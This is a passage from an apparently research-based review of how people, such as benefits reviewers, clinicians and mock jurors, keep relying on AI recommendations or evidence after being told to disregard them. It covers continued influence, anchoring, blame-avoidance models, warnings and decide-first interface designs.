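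People can also fail to recognize that advice is bad. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, participants estimated health risks using experts' advice and read how each expert had drawn the sample behind it. The advice strongly affected their estimates even when the sample was seriously biased. A technical note about a flaw in an AI's training data may therefore do little to reduce the influence of the AI's score unless it also states plainly that the score is worthless.

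Following advice is not a bias in itself. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, points out that when you bid for a four-bedroom house, the price of the three-bedroom house next door is a reasonable starting point. This argument applies to numbers that have some connection to the answer, but not to random numbers or a score from someone else's record.

The experiments also differ from most offices in that participants had already formed an opinion when they saw the useless number. The benefits reviewer sees the score first, so she has no earlier opinion to limit its influence, and the 10% figure may understate the effect on her.

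### Information that someone has taken back

Unlike participants in the useless-advice experiments, the reviewer believed the score when she read the file and learned only afterwards that it was wrong. Psychologists call the lasting effect of such information the continued influence effect.

In the standard experiment, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert developed in 1994 from earlier work, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet was empty. Many people who remember the correction still mention the paint or the gas when asked why there was so much smoke. They mention them much less often if the correction also gives another cause, such as evidence of arson. One explanation is that people prefer an incorrect account of the fire to an incomplete one.

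The score leads a reviewer to explain a three-month gap in the claimant's address history as a sign that the claimant is hiding something. When the technical team withdraws the score, the gap remains, and fraud is still her only explanation for it. On this account, she would find the score much easier to disregard if someone told her that the claimant had spent those months in hospital.

A fraud score is also an accusation against a person, and research on accusations has produced conflicting results. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans in the main analyses. Participants read mock social media posts about many fictional candidates. Some candidates were accused of misconduct and a second post refuted the accusation, some were accused with no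 refutation, and others were not accused. Participants rated candidates whose accusations had been refuted lower than candidates who were never accused, by 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. If people's rating differences followed a bell curve, about 70% of participants would have rated the falsely accused candidates lower on average, compared with 50% if refutation worked perfectly.

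The effect fell to about 0.27 after half an hour and was the same size two days later. Forgetting the refutation does not seem to explain the effect. When Cohen and colleagues looked only at candidates whose posts participants later recognized correctly, the immediate effect was still 0.33 and 0.41. People who relied more on intuition, younger people, and those who knew less about digital media were more susceptible, but political orientation made no difference.

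Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn’t he?*, found a weaker pattern. Their participants formed an impression of a fictitious man from statements about his behaviour, for example that John had kicked his dog hard in the head for not coming when called. The researchers then retracted the statement for some participants. An earlier study had found no continued influence in any of its four experiments, and Mickelberg and colleagues suspected that its method, which had people update their rating as they read, might have hidden the effect. With a changed method, the retracted statement still affected people's impressions in one of three experiments, but participants discounted it fully in the other two.

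The experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has established which differences matter. The number of people to judge may be one. Participants who read about a single John could give the retraction their full attention, while Cohen and colleagues' participants had to keep track of many candidates, along with accusations or refutations about some of them. An overseer's caseload is more like the task with many candidates. Participants may also have doubted a refutation on social media more than a researcher's flat statement that something was untrue.

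Such doubts can make continued influence partly rational. Suppose the documents alone would lead the reviewer to put the chance of fraud at 30%, and a valid score of 87 would raise it to 70%. The technical team says that the score is worthless, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that they are right. Her estimate should then be

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%

Residual influence is (34 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 0.1, even though she has made no mistake. In this simple model, the rational residual influence equals the probability that the retraction is wrong. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments about the causes of events that fit this argument. Continued influence was notably larger among people who said they did not believe the retraction, while excluding people who had forgotten it made no difference.

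However, doubt about the retraction would justify the residual influence of 0.45 in Golding and Hauselt's teaching assistant experiment only if students thought the retraction was almost as likely to be false as true. Doubt also cannot justify using numbers that people accept are random. An agency can test how much doubt contributes by asking reviewers how likely the technical team is to be right and comparing their answers with their decisions.

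### When disagreement makes an error costlier

All the explanations so far concern what a person thinks about the case. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use an economic model to show how a recommendation can change a person's decision without changing their beliefs. They assume that a mistake feels worse when it goes against the recommendation. For example, a doctor who skips a test and misses a disease is in more trouble if the software advised the test. Their reasons for the assumption are that institutions may audit or blame people who deviate, and that people may treat the recommended action as a reference point and dislike losses relative to it.

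Suppose denying an honest claim and paying a fraudulent one would each cause the reviewer 1 unit of regret. She thinks a claim has a 40% chance of being fraudulent. Her expected regret is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if she pays it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she denies it, so she pays.

Now suppose the recommendation in the file is "deny". If she pays the claim and it is fraudulent, she loses 1 extra unit because her manager will ask why she ignored the system. Her expected loss from paying rises to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while her expected loss from denying is still 0.6. She denies the claim, although she still believes the claimant is probably honest.

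If going wrongly against "approve" also costs 1 extra unit, her rule for denying a claim is as follows.

| Recommendation in the file | She denies if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1/(1 + 1) = 50% |
| Deny | 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 33% |
| Approve | (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 67% |

Even an uninformative recommendation therefore decides every file in which she puts the chance of fraud between 33% and 67%. These are the doubtful files, where the agency most needs her judgement.

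Telling a claims reviewer to disregard a recommendation may not remove her fear of being blamed for departing from it. Even if the technical team convinces her that the score is worthless, she may expect trouble if a claim she paid turns out to be fraudulent and the record shows that it was marked "deny". The agency has to remove the recommendation from the record and make clear that nobody will hold a departure from it against her. If the recommendation then stops influencing her decisions, fear of blame was probably the cause.

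The model is derived from assumptions and does not show how large the extra penalty for overriding a recommendation is in practice. Fear of blame is also an unlikely explanation for the results of the useless-advice experiments, because participants had little reason to worry about contradicting a number that the researchers had called useless. It is a more plausible explanation in an office with audits and managers. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers issue recommendations less often when people are reluctant to override them, and let the system answer "don't know" or stay silent when it is unsure. This withholds some information but leaves people free to act on what they know.

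### Expert reviewers who received a correction

Some experts seem able to revise a judgement fully. At academic conferences in computer science, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their scores, but they seldom do. At one large conference in 2016, 9.8% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied. This may be because reviewers anchor on their first scores.

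In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students. Each reviewed the same fake paper for a mock conference during a half-hour video call. An animated figure presented the paper's main result, a large improvement. The control group saw the working animation from the start. For the other half of the reviewers, it was stuck on its first frame, which showed an improvement of less than 2%. Once these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

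The frozen figure was a good choice because it was obviously not the authors' fault, so reviewers had no reason to punish them for it. The corrected paper was also identical to the one the control group read. The trial has the three results needed to measure residual influence, although the exposed and corrected scores come from the same reviewers.

| Mean score | Control (U) | Before the correction (E) | After the correction (D) | Residual influence |
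|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evaluation (1 to 4) | 2.35 | 1.91 | 2.39 | −0.08 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 6.04 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 0.25 |

The reviewers fully corrected their scores for the quality of the paper's evaluation, which the figure directly affected. They made up three quarters of the difference in their overall scores. Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring on either score.

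The overall score is weak evidence, however, because the frozen figure had lowered it by only about half a point, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Liu and colleagues measured differences by the chance that a random control reviewer gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, where 50% means no difference. This chance was 59% before the correction and an estimated 50% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the later estimate ran from 40% to 61%, which includes the earlier value, so the reviewers may have made no correction at all. The result is firmer for the evaluation score, where the chance was 64% before the correction and the interval afterwards, 38% to 59%, excluded that value.

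The correction may have worked less well for reviewers who felt unsure of their judgement. Their overall scores after it averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for unsure reviewers in the control group. Confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups. Each group had only 13 unsure reviewers, and Liu and colleagues treat the difference as a lead for future research.

The trial gives some reason for optimism about overseers, but their task is harder. The researchers were revising their own scores, whereas an overseer has to set aside someone else's recommendation. Treffenstädt notes that studies comparing explanations of why people underuse advice have found little support for anchoring on their own first estimate, so a person's own opinion may be a weaker anchor than an outside number. The researchers also received a better figure to replace the bad one and could see what had gone wrong. When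 the technical team withdraws the fraud score, the reviewer gets nothing in its place. A corrected score for the right claimant might help her set the first one aside, but she would then be relying on the system again.

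## Experiments in which people see AI output they should discount

There is no known published experiment in which people see an AI recommendation and then learn that they should ignore it, though one may exist. Schultze's study came fairly close. Its participants believed that a computer had drawn their useless advice at random, but nobody had presented those numbers as a system's considered recommendation. The case for applying the courtroom findings to overseers therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence.

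### A confession made by AI

The closest experiment to a direct test used fabricated evidence instead of a recommendation. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a one-minute deepfake video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Software had swapped one actor's face for another's.

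The second of their three experiments has all the groups needed to calculate residual influence. Some people saw the deepfake without a warning, and others first read a warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". They also explained their answers.

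| Measure | Confession inaudible (U) | Deepfake, no warning (E) | Deepfake, told it was fake (D) | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of guilt | −0.29 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Judged Carter guilty because of the video | 10% | 87% | 47% | 0.48 |

The warning removed between half and two thirds of the video's effect. The estimate is imprecise because the warned group had only 34 people, and the ratings are consistent with a remaining influence anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

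People who did not believe the warning accounted for some of the remaining influence, but probably not all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Those 52 rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, the same as the whole warned group, while the control group's average was −0.40.

Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the framing of the task might explain the result. Carter did not exist, so participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge, just as film viewers accept that a villain is guilty even though an actor plays him. This explanation would not justify the benefits reviewer's use of a score from someone else's record.

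The warning may also have worked by making people more sceptical in general. Another group read only that deepfake videos exist. They were no more likely than unwarned people to think the video was fake, but they rated Carter's guilt at 0.73, almost as low as the group with the specific warning. Similarly, a warning about lawyers' motives led Hougham's jurors to give less weight to the other evidence.

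Participants also relied on what they saw in the video. Most of those who correctly identified the deepfake mentioned something odd about the video, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the same warning on a genuine recording of the scene, average guilt fell only from 2.18 to 1.29, a residual influence of 0.64. A reviewer who learns that a fraud score of 87 is faulty is more like the people who saw the genuine recording. The score looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so she has to rely on what the technical team tells her.

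Her task is also harder because participants read the warning before they saw the video. A follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fake witness who accused someone else of a crime. Giving people further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning work better, although suspicion had helped mock jurors in the experiments by Fein and colleagues.

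The timing in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* is closer to the reviewer's situation. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggested sentence endings favoured one side. Their own attitudes moved toward that side. Warning them about the bias, either before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the effect.

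This is discouraging for an agency that plans to correct errors by sending a notice, but attitudes are weak evidence of how people decide cases. A participant may have found one of the suggested arguments convincing, and learning that the assistant was biased does not make the argument wrong. Participants had also written some of the suggestions into their own text, whereas a reviewer only reads a fraud score. The effect was weaker among people who only read the suggestions.

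### How far people should move toward AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice measure how far people move toward advice they are free to use. The main objection to calling this movement anchoring is that people should move toward good advice, since a reviewer who ignored an accurate system would make worse decisions.

How far she should move depends on how accurate she and the AI are. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is

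(her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the AI's typical error)²]

Suppose an overseer's estimates of home care are typically off by 4 hours a week. If the AI's estimates are also typically off by 4 hours, she should give its figure a weight of 16/(16 + 16), or 0.5. The best weight rises to 0.8 if the AI is typically off by 2 hours, and falls to 0.2 if it is off by 8. A measured weight of 0.5 could therefore be too high, too low or right.

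This problem affects the best recent study of experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

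The experts' average weight of advice was 0.51 (0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it). In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7%), an expert who started on the correct side of a threshold used for DNA testing followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the movement toward the AI as anchoring bias, but they also cite research suggesting that giving independent advice a weight of about 0.5 is rational. The AI also seems to have helped. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Experts should also rely more on the AI when they hurry if hurrying makes their own estimates worse.

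The size of the movement is uncertain too, because the study's version of the measure doesn't distinguish movement toward the AI's figure from movement away from it. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60%, and the expert's second estimate is 30%. The ordinary weight of advice is (30 − 40)/(60 − 40), or −0.5, which is negative because the expert moved away from the AI's figure. The study's measure divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. The result is 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, which looks like partial agreement. An expert who ignored the AI but gave slightly different answers on different days would also get a positive score.

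Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted the expert's second estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. This method takes account of direction, but the AI's figure and the expert's second estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image, so they would tend to agree even if the expert had never seen the AI's figure. If all three estimates were equally accurate, with small and unrelated errors, the AI's figure would get a weight of nearly 0.5 even if it had no influence on the expert.

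The AI probably influenced the experts, but the study cannot show by how much, or whether they would have done better to resist it. A comparison group of experts who judged the images twice without the AI would have settled both questions. Because nobody told the experts to ignore the AI, the study also cannot show whether they could have done so.

### Separating sensible use from anchoring

Researchers have tried to avoid the objection by choosing advice that is usually wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The advice came from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

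In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI, no payment | AI shown, no payment | No AI, payment | AI shown, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |
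| Answered wrongly | 38% | 92% | 34% | 79% |

Payment doubled the accuracy of people who saw the AI's answers, but they were right only about half as often as people without the AI. They also rarely declined to answer. Under the payment rule, the average person who saw the AI's answers would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for a person without the AI. In two earlier experiments, where participants had to request the advice, payment made them request it less often.

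Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of payment that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to. Some participants clearly could do better when they had a reason to. But most of the advice's effect remained when participants were paid, and 10 cents is too little to show whether they were unwilling or unable to overcome the rest.

They also argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This goes too far, because participants did not know that the researchers had picked a model that usually failed on these questions. Better models often answered all but the hardest one correctly, so a person used to a good chatbot had some reason to trust the answer on the screen. The experiment shows that trusting the AI led people to give up answers they would otherwise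 have got right, but not that they trusted it after they had reason not to.

Experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), which Marcoccia and colleagues summarize, have the same limitation. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether a chatbot's answers were correct. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the effect. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Because the manipulation was secret, some people may have reasonably relied on a tool that had worked well for them before.

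A test is fairer if people have evidence that the AI is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had each participant discuss a series of reasoning questions with either a helpful chatbot, which always argued for the right answer, or an unhelpful one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one persuaded them no more often.

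People can therefore learn to distrust a bad system, but they needed to be shown its mistakes. A benefits reviewer seldom finds out whether a claim she denied was honest, so she is unlikely to learn from experience that the fraud score is faulty. She depends on the technical team to notice and tell her.

In an experiment on stock advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) varied only whether the AI adapted its argument to the participant's style or personal circumstances. The participants and the AI had the same facts about the stocks, and the recommendation stayed the same. Participants who received personalised advice rated it as less correct but moved further toward it. This happened even though they acknowledged its influence and could often tell that the AI was using their circumstances.

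If people changed their decisions only because of what the advice told them about the stocks, personalisation should have made no difference. This doesn't prove that something else influenced them, since a person's circumstances can matter to an investment decision. But people's opinions of the advice didn't match how they used it, which is a reason for an agency to be cautious about relying on reviewers' opinions. A reviewer may honestly describe the fraud score as poor and still deny more claims because of it.

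Researchers can also ask for probabilities before and after the advice and compare the change with the one that probability theory requires. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim has a 40% chance of being fraudulent. She then sees a recommendation to deny from a system that correctly classifies 80% of fraudulent claims and 80% of honest ones. Her new estimate should be

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

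She uses the advice well if she moves to 73%, but gives it too much weight if she moves to 90%. The 73% figure depends on how accurate the system is on cases like hers, and it assumes that she did not already base her 40% on the facts the system used. In an office, the system's accuracy and the overlap in facts are both likely to be unclear.

An instruction to disregard the AI's output removes most of these difficulties. Once the technical team tells the reviewer that the score belongs to another claimant, she should give it zero weight, however accurate the system usually is. Researchers no longer need to work out how much the score should have changed her decision, because they can compare her decision with those of people who never saw the score. If the pathologists had learned that the AI had analysed the wrong slide, a weight of 0.5 or even 0.1 would have been an error.

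Her only remaining defence is that the technical team might be mistaken, and she loses that defence when the agency bans an accurate score for policy reasons.

The missing experiment matters because studies of ordinary AI advice mix sensible learning with unwanted influence. Large effects in those studies show that AI advice usually has a substantial effect that an instruction to ignore it would need to remove, but they do not show that overseers would fail to disregard a withdrawn recommendation.

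### What remains after the AI is gone

An agency that discovers a fault in an AI system may switch the whole system off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested how people make decisions after that happens. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. For half of them, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest, if it had more light cells than dark ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples, but under the first version of the rule it always labelled samples with 40% dark cells as diseased, although they were healthy.

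In the second experiment, people working alone misclassified 6% of these samples, and people with the AI misclassified 35%. Everyone then classified new samples without the AI, and those who had used it earlier still made more errors of the same kind. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the experiment with 86 medical students and found a larger lasting effect.

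| Participants | Errors while the AI was on (with AI, without) | Errors after the AI was off (earlier AI users, others) | Share of extra errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people recruited online | 35%, 6% | 18%, 5% | 0.45 |
| 86 medical students | 35%, 1% | 26%, 1% | 0.74 |

The last column resembles residual influence, but it measures a habit that people had picked up from the AI and were applying to new samples. Those samples came with no recommendation to set aside.

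In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was switched off, a drop too small to be statistically significant. No group worked without the AI throughout, so practice or fatigue may have affected the second figure.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) points out that people may perform worse after losing a tool because they no longer have its help, even if the tool has not changed them. The loss of help cannot explain these results, because people who had never used the AI found the samples easy.

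Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also distinguish between a change in how well people tell cases apart and a change in where they draw the line between two answers. Vicente and Matute's participants seem to have moved the line. They still classified almost all the clearer samples correctly, but they began to call a sample diseased when it had somewhat fewer dark cells than the rule required. They also did this with samples that were exactly half dark and half light, which the AI had never shown them. Among the medical students, 76% of the AI group's answers on these samples matched the AI's bias, compared with 39% of the control group's.

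Vicente and colleagues appear to have analysed each diagnosis as if it were independent, although every student made dozens of them. This makes small differences look more certain than they are, which casts doubt on their finding that students who had used the AI did slightly better on the other samples. But the 25-point difference on the samples where the AI was weak is too large for this to explain.

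*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect in another task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of cases where the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased.

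Vicente and Matute's experiments did not tell participants that the AI had been wrong, so a participant might reasonably have thought that its advice reflected something about the disease that the simple rule left out. In the first two experiments, people who made the same errors as the AI more often also rated it as more accurate, so many of them had probably not noticed its errors. This relationship disappeared in the third experiment, where about 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes.

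The courtroom studies don't cover habits that people pick up over many cases. A benefits reviewer who has processed hundreds of files with a faulty system may have learned from it to treat gaps in an address history as fraud. If the agency withdraws the system and tells her to ignore its old scores, she can obey and still apply that lesson to new claimants the system never scored. The agency should tell her which kinds of claims the system misjudged, as well as which scores to ignore.

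### Advice from machines and from people

The courtroom findings would apply less well to AI if people treated its output very differently from what other people tell them. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, chatbots persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A record of good advice also helped the chatbots more than the human advisers.

However, the human advisers were other participants, and chatbots may argue better than they do. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot was much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer the AI had picked as correct. A fraud score comes without arguments, so the gap of 18 percentage points probably overstates how much harder a fraud score is to resist than a colleague's opinion.

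Comparisons of numerical advice point the same way, but less directly. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 for advice from algorithms in one well-known study, and about 0.30 for advice in general. These figures come from different experiments, and the advice may also have differed in quality. When Hütter and Fiedler varied only whether advice supposedly came from a human or a computer, it made no difference.

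The basic difficulty of disregarding information is probably similar for human and machine sources. The practical difference is that the AI has a track record, which a witness in a mock trial lacks. If Jones and colleagues' result applies to scores as well as conversations, experience with a good system could make its occasional faulty output harder to disregard than courtroom research suggests.

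### People who resist AI advice

In a lie-detection experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants made a guess and could then switch to an AI's guess. Those who learned that the AI was less accurate than they had expected relied on it less. The least accurate version of the AI was right 20% of the time, and participants thought their own guesses were more likely to be right than that.

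Suspicion can have the same effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that talking with ChatGPT did less to correct people's misconceptions when they thought ChatGPT was biased against their political party. This fits the mock-jury finding that people discount information when they distrust its source. But relying on suspicion is risky, since here it made people less willing to give up false beliefs.

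People also resist advice that would help them. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who worried about how their use of AI would look to others followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than a comparison group, although they knew the AI was 85% accurate. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 points. This implies that the answers they chose instead were right only about 25% of the time, because 4.5% × (85% − 25%) = 2.7%.

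An overseer who rejects recommendations to prove her independence could do similar harm. An agency that praised reviewers for overriding the system might get more overrides but not better decisions.

People may be more resistant to an AI's recommendations for a while after it makes a visible mistake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated probabilities before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the AI had contradicted something they were nearly sure of and they had kept their original estimate, they changed their estimate on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Controlling for participant and task removed most of this difference. People who seldom change their minds are more likely both to dismiss the AI's apparent mistakes and to ignore its next recommendation.

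These studies show that people can give AI advice less weight when they have a reason to, but not that they can ignore it completely. Discounting the advice was also easier in these studies than it is in many offices. In the lie-detection experiment, participants had already made a guess and could ignore the AI by sticking with it, whereas the benefits reviewer has no earlier answer to go back to.

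## Experiments on warnings and on deciding before seeing the AI output

An agency can make reviewers decide before they see the AI's output, so that they have their own earlier answer to go back to. An easier option is to leave the output on the screen and warn reviewers that it may be wrong. Experiments on both remedies mostly measure how often people follow wrong advice that they haven't been told to ignore.

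### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three University of Deusto experiments that reuse the cell-classification task from their earlier work. Ten of the 60 samples had one particular mix of cells, and the simulated AI was again wrong about all ten. Participants again classified more samples after the researchers switched the AI off.

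Of the 175 students in the first experiment, some were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, which had 198 and 243 participants, some read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

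| Experiment and message | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that developers should state how often a system is wrong rather than how often it is right. The evidence is weak because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance.

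The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Both experiments used the same wording, so the fairest estimate combines them. Weighted by the number of participants, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. This difference may overstate the warning's benefit, because the unwarned groups read only that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. A warning may help less at an agency that doesn't begin by praising its software.

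Only the third experiment has all three groups (warned, unwarned and without AI) needed to calculate a ratio like residual influence. While the AI was on, this ratio was (32 − 4)/(35 − 4), or 0.90, so the warning removed about a tenth of the AI's effect. Warned people made eight times as many of these errors as people without AI.

After the AI was turned off, the same ratio was (15 − 6)/(24 − 6), or 0.5. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning protected people at this stage, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Sklansky warned against reading a nonsignificant difference as "no difference".

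A general warning leaves people to work out which recommendations are wrong. That should have been easy in such a simple task, and about 85% of the warned participants in the third experiment said afterwards that they had noticed errors by the AI. A fraud score is harder for a benefits reviewer to check, so a general warning would probably help her even less.

### Explanations, training and accountability

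In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Its wrong suggestions led people into errors whether they came as labels alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text, even though explanations are meant to help people spot bad advice. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. Expertise helped a little, but tutors did no better than the online participants when the AI gave its reasoning.

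*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation changes how often people follow advice from whether it helps them tell good advice from bad. In this experiment, more detailed advice and written explanations affected how often participants followed the AI when it was right, but did not detectably help them override it when it was wrong. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials (20.8% when its advice was correct and 9.7% when it was incorrect), so about two in three overrides rejected correct advice.

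People may also fail to correct the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants checked an algorithm's percentile estimates of how well people had performed. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. Their adjustments averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones. Even in the right direction, a correction of 9.6 percentiles leaves well over half of a 26-percentile error.

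Doctors trained in AI literacy can still be misled by bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy before they worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

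Accountability could help if reviewers had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. But it is easier to monitor how closely they follow the AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), for example, a human resources evaluator could see how much some workers relied on AI recommendations. This monitoring gives people a reason to depart from good advice as well as bad, as people worried about their image did in an earlier experiment.

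### Early work on deciding first

Researchers who measure weight of advice have always asked people for an estimate before showing them the advice. Around 2019, AI researchers began to study this step as a possible remedy. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested it as one of several ways of presenting risk scores in experiments on pretrial release and loans.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. These functions reduced reliance on wrong AI recommendations compared with simply showing an explanation. But people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Sommers and Kassin's jurors who enjoyed thinking hard also followed instructions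 more selectively, so both remedies may be least effective for the reviewers who need them most.

Two later studies directly compared showing people the AI output before and after they made their own judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists anchored on AI findings when they saw them before assessing the image. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system either before or after their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their decisions.

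The order of information matters even when people don't have to commit to an answer first. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading an AI summary and reviews by other users. The AI summary influenced their ratings much more when it came first, while the user reviews had about the same influence in either position. So an office that can't require a separate first decision might still reduce the influence of a fraud score by moving it from the top of the file to the end. However, rating products is very different from deciding on benefits, and the AI summary still had some influence when it came later.

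### A trial with clinicians

These studies give good reason to let the human go first, but the best recent trial with professionals does not show that doing so improves accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 American clinicians to diagnose written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI also compared the two opinions.

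Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI output scored 75% at first and 82% after revising, while those who saw the AI output first scored 85%. The difference between the final scores was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI output first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

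This result is unsurprising because the AI scored 87% or 90% on its own (Everett and colleagues give both figures). Clinicians gained by moving toward its answers, and a design that slowed them down had little bad advice to protect them from. The trial does not report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, where an overseer is most needed. Among the clinicians who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion improved the scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. Some of these changes may have come from looking at a case twice.

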